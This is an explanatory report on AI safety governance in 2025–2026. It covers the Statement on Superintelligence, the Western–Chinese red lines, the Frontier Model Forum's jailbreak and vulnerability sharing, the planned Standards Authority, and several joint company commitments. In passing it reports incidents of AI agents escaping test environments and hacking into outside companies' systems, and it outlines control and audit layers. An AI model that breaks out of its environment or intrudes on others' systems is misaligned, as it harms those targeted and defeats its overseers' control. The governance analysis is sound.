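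The Future of Life Institute made its most far-reaching demand in October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the largest AI companies did not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after publication, and the institute counted 134,015 by September 2026. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

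Critics including Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work and that enforcing one would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of shared aims can motivate people to work out the details later. Both points are fair, though Alexander's depends on somebody doing that work. The pause letter had included more detail than most such appeals, but companies ignored it, so a fuller plan probably would not have won over the developers.

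### Western and Chinese scientists

A pause limited to Western companies would leave out Chinese developers, who are among their main competitors. Since October 2023, the main regular channel between Western and Chinese scientists on AI safety has been the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings that each end in a joint statement. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened them with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum runs the meetings.

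The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house in England. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. In paraphrase, an AI system should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
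- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

These are more specific than the Asilomar principles, and a developer could test a model for some of them. Later meetings in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025 discussed how governments and companies might enforce such limits. The Shanghai statement called for governments to require frontier developers to demonstrate that their systems were safe before deployment, and for red lines that countries could verify. The participants are mainly senior academics, and some of them advise officials at home. They can discover where the two sides agree while their governments are barely talking, but they cannot commit a Chinese or American company to anything.

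The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in April that year attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Chinese institutions. It builds on an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired. It divides safety research into assessing the risks of a system, developing systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use.

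The *Consensus* argues that rivals share an interest in some of this work. A method for detecting that a model is deceiving its operators, for example, would protect a Chinese developer as much as an American one, and sharing it would not necessarily help either build a more capable model. But some safety techniques also improve the product, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Like the Puerto Rico letter ten years earlier, the *Consensus* could attract wide support because it dealt with research and not with the speed of development.

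### The employees' statement of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies focused on the speed of development. According to Axios, OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The Beijing statement had set a red line against seriously harmful cyberattacks by an AI system acting alone. It is debatable whether this incident crossed that line, and the scientists had not appointed anyone to decide.

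The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the statement, leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need the option to slow AI development to gain time, but the tools to do this across the whole frontier do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back an international project to develop technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

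The statement is a request for the means to slow development if that becomes necessary, not for any company to slow down now. Many headlines suggested a broader request. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), for example, presented the statement as an appeal to slow down.

The number of signatures rose quickly in the first days:

- 28 July: 1,134, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*
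- 29 July: 1,171 on the statement's own website, and more than 1,200 by the afternoon, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*
- 30 July: 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026)
- 2 August: 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison

This list included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The pause letter had more than 20 times as many signatures, but most of its signatories had no say in what the leading laboratories did. Gold reported that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

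Some signatories had reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Their comments, quoted by The Decoder, suggest that a proposal for a specific limit would have attracted far fewer signatures.

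*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by people with considerable influence over AI companies, asks a government for help on the grounds that neither a company nor a country can easily slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, accepted this argument and commented that the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved".

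There is a good practical case for Schulman's suggestion. A company can design a way to measure progress or verify a slowdown without slowing down itself, so the first to start would lose little. Developers also know more than officials about what happens inside a training run, and a government that later decided to act could adopt a method they had already tried. However, companies might design something that suits them, or a rival might refuse to join. In September 2026, Amodei took up part of the idea when he promised embedded evaluators.

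## Permanent bodies set up by AI companies

Schulman proposed designing tools for a slowdown, which takes staff, money and regular meetings. Unlike an open letter, a permanent body can provide these. AI companies have founded two that do, the Partnership on AI in 2016 and the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In 2026, three companies began planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

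| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | American charity | American trade association | Private body; form not announced |
| **Members** | More than 100 companies, universities, campaign groups and others | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it |
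| **Entry conditions** | Support for general tenets | Frontier models, published safety guidelines, three years of funding | Undecided |
| **Money** | Companies and foundations | Members' fees | Not announced |
| **Who decides** | Board with company and outside directors | Board of members' representatives | Leadership under discussion |
| **Output** | Guidance and reports | Technical reports, research grants, confidential warnings | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
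| **Power over a member that does not comply** | Cannot fine or inspect | No published penalty | Not announced |

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel in 2008, was one of the Partnership's first two chairs. The founders wanted companies to discuss the effects of AI with their critics, so they offered people from outside the companies half the seats on the board. The first outside directors included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI.

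Members of the Partnership on AI support a list of general tenets, one of which is to oppose AI technologies that would violate human rights. The Partnership cannot inspect a member's products or fine it for ignoring the tenets, so a member that breaks them risks little more than embarrassment.

Most of the Partnership's output is guidance. In 2019 it published a report on software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The report set out ten requirements, which existing tools largely failed to meet. In 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of AI-generated images, video and sound, and OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the first supporters. Supporters agreed to write up how they applied the framework, so outsiders can see what each company claims to have done. Later that year the Partnership issued draft guidance on releasing large AI models,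 which recommended that developers do more as their models became more capable.

In October 2020 the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership, complaining in its letter that civil society's role there was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaign groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it did not expect the Partnership to support one. Earlier that year the Partnership had published a guide explaining how facial recognition works, which did not call for a ban.

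A ban on facial recognition would have been much harder for the founding companies to accept than criticism of court software, because Amazon, Microsoft and IBM all sold the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, all three restricted sales within four days of one another. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. The companies announced these decisions separately, and the Partnership played no visible part in them. This fits Access Now's complaint, although years of discussion with critics may have made the companies more willing to act.

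The Partnership also lost Baidu, its first Chinese member, in 2020. Its broad membership remains its main advantage, because it includes campaign groups that can raise objections no competitor would. But companies are unlikely to describe an unfixed weakness in their models to more than 100 organisations.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it focuses on serious risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed six members in testimony to a committee of the US Congress (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The list did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

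American tax law treats the Forum as a business association, which exists to serve its industry's common interests. Such associations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees Meserole's work. The founders had also planned to appoint outsiders. In *Our purpose*, the Forum's 2023 launch announcement, they promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds within months. The Forum's website still described this board as planned in 2024, but by September 2026 its description of the Forum's governance no longer mentioned one.

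The entry conditions became more specific after the launch. At first the founders invited companies that developed and deployed frontier models, were dedicated to safety and were willing to join in shared projects, as Campus Technology (2023) reported. By September 2024 applicants had to supply evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out these requirements:

- the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
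- a public acknowledgement that such models pose risks, with published guidelines for assessing and reducing them
- a process for reviewing safety that may lead the company to delay or suspend a release
- support for safety research, including evaluations by outsiders
- participation in the Forum's work and at least three years of financial support

The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. A company can therefore join with a model that is behind its rivals' latest releases.

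These conditions require a company to have a procedure that could delay a model, but not to promise a delay in any particular case. The published criteria also do not specify what happens if a member later weakens its guidelines. A developer that wants to join the Forum has some reason to publish a safety framework, but once it has joined, the pressure to follow that framework must come mostly from elsewhere.

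The Forum's technical reports are meant to make these frameworks easier to compare. Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* lists a February 2025 report on thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which a developer should take further precautions, and one from March on how to report tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. If two companies use the same categories, an outsider can more easily tell which has set the stricter limit. The reports are advisory, so members can still choose different limits.

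The Forum also pays for research. Its founders and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support independent work on testing frontier models. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute about the same amount in 2015, when the AI industry was far smaller.

### What the Forum's members may tell each other

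The Forum's most distinctive work is the exchange of confidential warnings. Before there was a formal agreement, its staff helped members notify researchers at rival companies about particular findings, such as several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, for example by disguising a dangerous request as fiction. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share such information regularly, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three categories:

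- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model. A member could describe the group behind an attack, its methods or the technical traces it left.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or operating without human control.

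Suppose company A discovers that a sequence of questions makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent. Company A may send the sequence to the other members through the Forum's confidential channel, because it is a vulnerability and concerns chemical weapons, one of the risks the agreement is meant to address. The other members can try the sequence on their own models and strengthen their safeguards if it works. Company A's planned release date or prices would not fit any of the categories, and sharing them could also raise antitrust concerns.

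The channel is open only to members. A member could not use it to warn xAI, a university laboratory or the public, but could contact any of them separately. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

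The agreement allows companies to share information but does not require it, whereas laws may require them to report incidents. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes incident reporting as typically a one-way duty, in which a company must inform an authority within a fixed time after something goes wrong. Under the agreement, a company can warn its rivals before any accident, but does not have to tell them about one afterwards.

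Members have some reason to share warnings even when they have no duty to. If the same jailbreak works on several models, a company can help its rivals prevent harm without giving up much of its own advantage. Other members may also stop sending warnings to a company that never sends any. Sharing warnings about new capabilities gives up more of a company's advantage, because telling rivals that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in software also tells them how far ahead the company is.

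The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. According to the update, the exchange supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but the update does not give the number of warnings, the companies that sent them or how quickly the others responded. Outsiders cannot tell whether all the members contribute or only one or two. In late 2026 the Forum also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help recipients decide which warnings are urgent. The most important score measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

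Members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were sharing methods for detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. The copying technique, distillation, trains one model on the answers of a better one. Meserole argues that this is also a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. That may well be true, but copying also costs the three companies sales, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would cooperate on safety at their own expense.

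The Forum may soon have a larger role. On 3 December 2026, US officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises about internal controls and audits. According to a White House statement reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the companies agreed to coordinate their efforts through the Forum and stressed that they need standards for auditing their controls. CNA's shorter report, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, confirms who took part but doesn't mention the Forum.

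Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not on Meserole's list of Forum members in June, while Amazon and Microsoft belonged to the Forum but did not sign. Unless Nvidia and xAI join, the Forum will need another arrangement for them, perhaps like the sharing it planned to try with outside companies.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In his June testimony, Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels for sharing information, which he thought would be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch". Three of the Forum's six members were soon planning a new institution, but for more than sharing information. They wanted a body that could do more than the Forum to put standards into practice and might test models itself.

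On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, publicly proposed a standards body with American backing. It would be either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers.

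Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei published his essay on pacing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had been cooperating for several weeks. He compared their work to the aviation industry, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

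The companies had first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

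On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead with the plan without government oversight. Almost everything known about it comes from this article, which relies on unnamed sources. A working group was discussing possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed science policy under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Some of the people being considered had not yet been approached.

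The working group planned four main tasks for the Authority:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model is released
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- setting out what developers must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made
- deciding which auditors are qualified to check them

Clearer definitions of existing promises could make a considerable difference. A company that promises to let outsiders test its models might claim to have kept its word whether it gives them three weeks and full access or three days and a public version. A standard could specify the minimum testing time and access. Approving auditors would address the incentive for companies to choose lenient ones. But if the companies controlled the Authority, they would also control the approval of their own auditors.

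AI companies already share some tests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, launched a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It gives a model thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the safety of its answers on a five-point scale. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret so that developers cannot simply train their models to pass. The benchmark is useful for comparing chatbots, but it is a poor test of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, because it only grades answers to single questions. The Authority would need harder tests and deeper access to the models.

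It is not clear what the Authority could do to a company that failed them. FINRA, whose private ownership the plan copies, works under the supervision of a government agency, and American brokers who deal with the public are generally required by law to belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and an expelled broker loses much of its business. No law would require an AI developer to join the Authority, so one that faced a serious penalty could leave and keep selling its models.

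Customers could supply some of that pressure. If banks or insurers refused to deal with developers that lacked the Authority's approval, expulsion would become expensive. Warehouses can put similar pressure on robot makers by writing a standard into their purchase contracts. Honest audits could help even without penalties, but only if developers are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

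Membership is another open question. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the Authority might include them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the criteria for deciding which models needed evaluation, and some people in the industry fear that its rules could keep out competitors, especially developers of open-weight models. But if it left those developers out, its members would face delays that some of their rivals avoided.

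The Authority might also duplicate the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Some members of the working group doubted that the centre had enough resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to supplement its work. The group had not decided whether the Authority would run its own tests or how it would divide the work with the centre. 李 reports that a person who had been involved in the Forum's work was sceptical of the whole approach and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

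The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An October report that it had already launched appears to be wrong, or at least premature. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished on 2 December, reviews what followed Amodei's September essay and finds "no new laws, no real enforcement", but does not mention a new standards body. On 3 December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies planning the Authority, were among those that agreed to coordinate through the Forum. They may still intend to open the Authority in 2027, but in early December they were using the Forum.

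## Joint promises made to governments

Since 2023, AI companies have made joint promises to governments in five main texts. One is the White House accord, which its signatories now plan to carry out through the Forum. Unlike most open letters, these texts commit the companies themselves. Officials can also cite them when a company fails to keep its promises, but only the European text is tied to a law that allows fines.

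| Text | Companies | Main promise | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments**, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test new models and report publicly on them | None | Nobody named |
| **Seoul commitments**, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that remain too risky | February 2025 | The company itself, with reports to the public and its government |
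| **EU code of practice**, July 2025 | About two dozen at first | Assess and limit serious risks and report to the regulator | Legal duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office |
| **White House accord**, September 2026 | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires |
| **Paris Call**, November 2026 | 10 | Build a shared evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms and early warning | None | Independent evaluators "as appropriate" |

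### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight promises. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the full text. In paraphrase, the companies promised to:

1. test models for dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying, partly with outside experts
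2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people tell whether sound or images come from AI
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they should be used
7. give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks
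8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report on a new model or offers rewards for finding flaws, but they cannot easily see how well it guards its model weights. The second promise required each company to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week. The eighth promise was to build useful AI, which the companies already planned to do. The text set no deadlines, because the companies were supposed to start immediately, and it named nobody to check compliance.

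The promises were narrower than the announcement suggested. In the government's fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems" before release. In the full text, promises about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The text does not specify whether the frontier is fixed at the best models of July 2023 or moves as the industry advances. If it is fixed, the promises cover almost every leading model since. If it moves, a company could release the world's second-best model without testing it and not break its promise.

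The fifth promise has gaps too. It covers sound and images but not text, and it exempts content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the standard voices of AI assistants.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The original seven companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The text of those promises does not mention a change of president, so on its own terms it did not lapse when Biden left office.

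### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories came from more countries than the White House group. They included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China, as well as xAI and most of the large American developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had risen to 20 by 7 February 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was not among them.

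Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments.

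Suppose a developer decides that no model should be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It has to test whether its new model can do this and monitor how close the model is to the threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer can add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant questions, and then estimate the remaining risk. It may continue only if it judges that this risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk that far, the developer has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

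This promise is much stronger than any made at the White House in 2023 because it can require a company to stop. A company that kept it would hold back a dangerous model even if every competitor released one. It would then be the careful developer facing a fast rival, which gets the worst result in both game tables above.

However, each company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. Its government has a say in the threshold only "as appropriate". The text also allows a company to change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. A company whose model exceeded a threshold could raise the threshold, explain why and argue that it had kept its promise. The text does rule out the vaguest thresholds, because under its terms it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

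Outsiders depend on the companies for information. The companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must also explain how outsiders are involved "if at all" in assessing risks and checking compliance, so a company could meet this requirement by saying that no outsiders are involved.

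### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the legal duties it covers are compulsory. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that place new general-purpose models on the European market to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

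The act states these duties briefly, and the code explains how to meet them in three chapters, on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and requires them to write a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control.

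As in Seoul, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and promises not to proceed above it. But it must send its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model before release. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Companies must also make a first report of any serious incident by a deadline that ranges from two days, when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some injuries and other harms.

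Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were also not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

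Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the law. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the act, and the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright, and it may get more requests for information. Signing gives less protection than following a listed standard under the EU's machinery rules, because authorities do not automatically presume that a signatory complies with the law.

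The Commission gave some leniency in the first year to signatories that acted in good faith but had not yet carried out all their commitments. From August 2026 the act allows it to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. A developer that breaks a promise in the code can therefore face a penalty if it has also broken the act. The code is the only one of the five texts with a regulator that can investigate and fine developers.

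### The White House accord of September 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he signed an accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as an apparent move away from government review and towards companies policing themselves.

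The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It calls for four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
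- **Internal team:** A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **External auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **Board committee:** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

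The clause on hacking followed incidents the companies had disclosed themselves. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models reaching beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each layer of oversight is meant to catch failures in the others. If engineers switch off a monitor because it slows their work, the internal team should notice. If that team keeps quiet to avoid trouble with its managers, the auditor should find the gap in monitoring and tell the board committee, whose members do not run the project.

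An auditor under this system checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the auditor's findings. The accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, whereas the Seoul commitments at least require each company to set its own.

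Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either. Under the accord, "every company" training and deploying frontier models should have robust controls, but its commitments apply only to the six that signed.

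Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that he saw "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. No court can enforce a moral obligation, but a president can apply pressure in other ways, such as public criticism or influence over federal contracts. According to the accord's text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

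The accord itself had no timetable. Officials and the six companies agreed on one on 3 December, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, attending for Musk's company. CNA quotes the White House's account of the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form its internal team
- hire an external auditor
- announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways

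The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. They can see whether a company announces a process by the end of December, and the company can name its auditor and board committee members. The quality of the controls is harder to judge. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor hired in December may not have minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. The standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different set unless their work through the Forum produces a common one.

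### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration in which both governments and companies made promises. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives its full text.

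The signatories first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks. It would cover misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that people lose control of a model. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. A standard format would make companies' results easier to compare, even without agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

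On responsibility, developers promise in the declaration to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The shutdown promise covers training and use inside the company as well as public products, which matters because some of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. It does not require a company to use the mechanism at any particular point, and it does not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For open-weight models, the declaration only asks developers to acknowledge the risk that someone will remove the safeguards.

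The third part is early warning. Companies and governments promise to share information about serious cyber incidents, cases in which AI systems escape control and other signs of serious harm. The wording on how they would do this is tentative. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, who could report a danger that their company had chosen not to share.

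Published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine governments and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report, takes its list of six governments and ten companies from the Canadian prime minister's office. The six governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati newspaper report, states that the leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting but only the other six governments signed. The Dutch government seems to have counted every national leader at the meeting as a signatory.

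The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Several of the ten do not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models. For example, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other developers' models.

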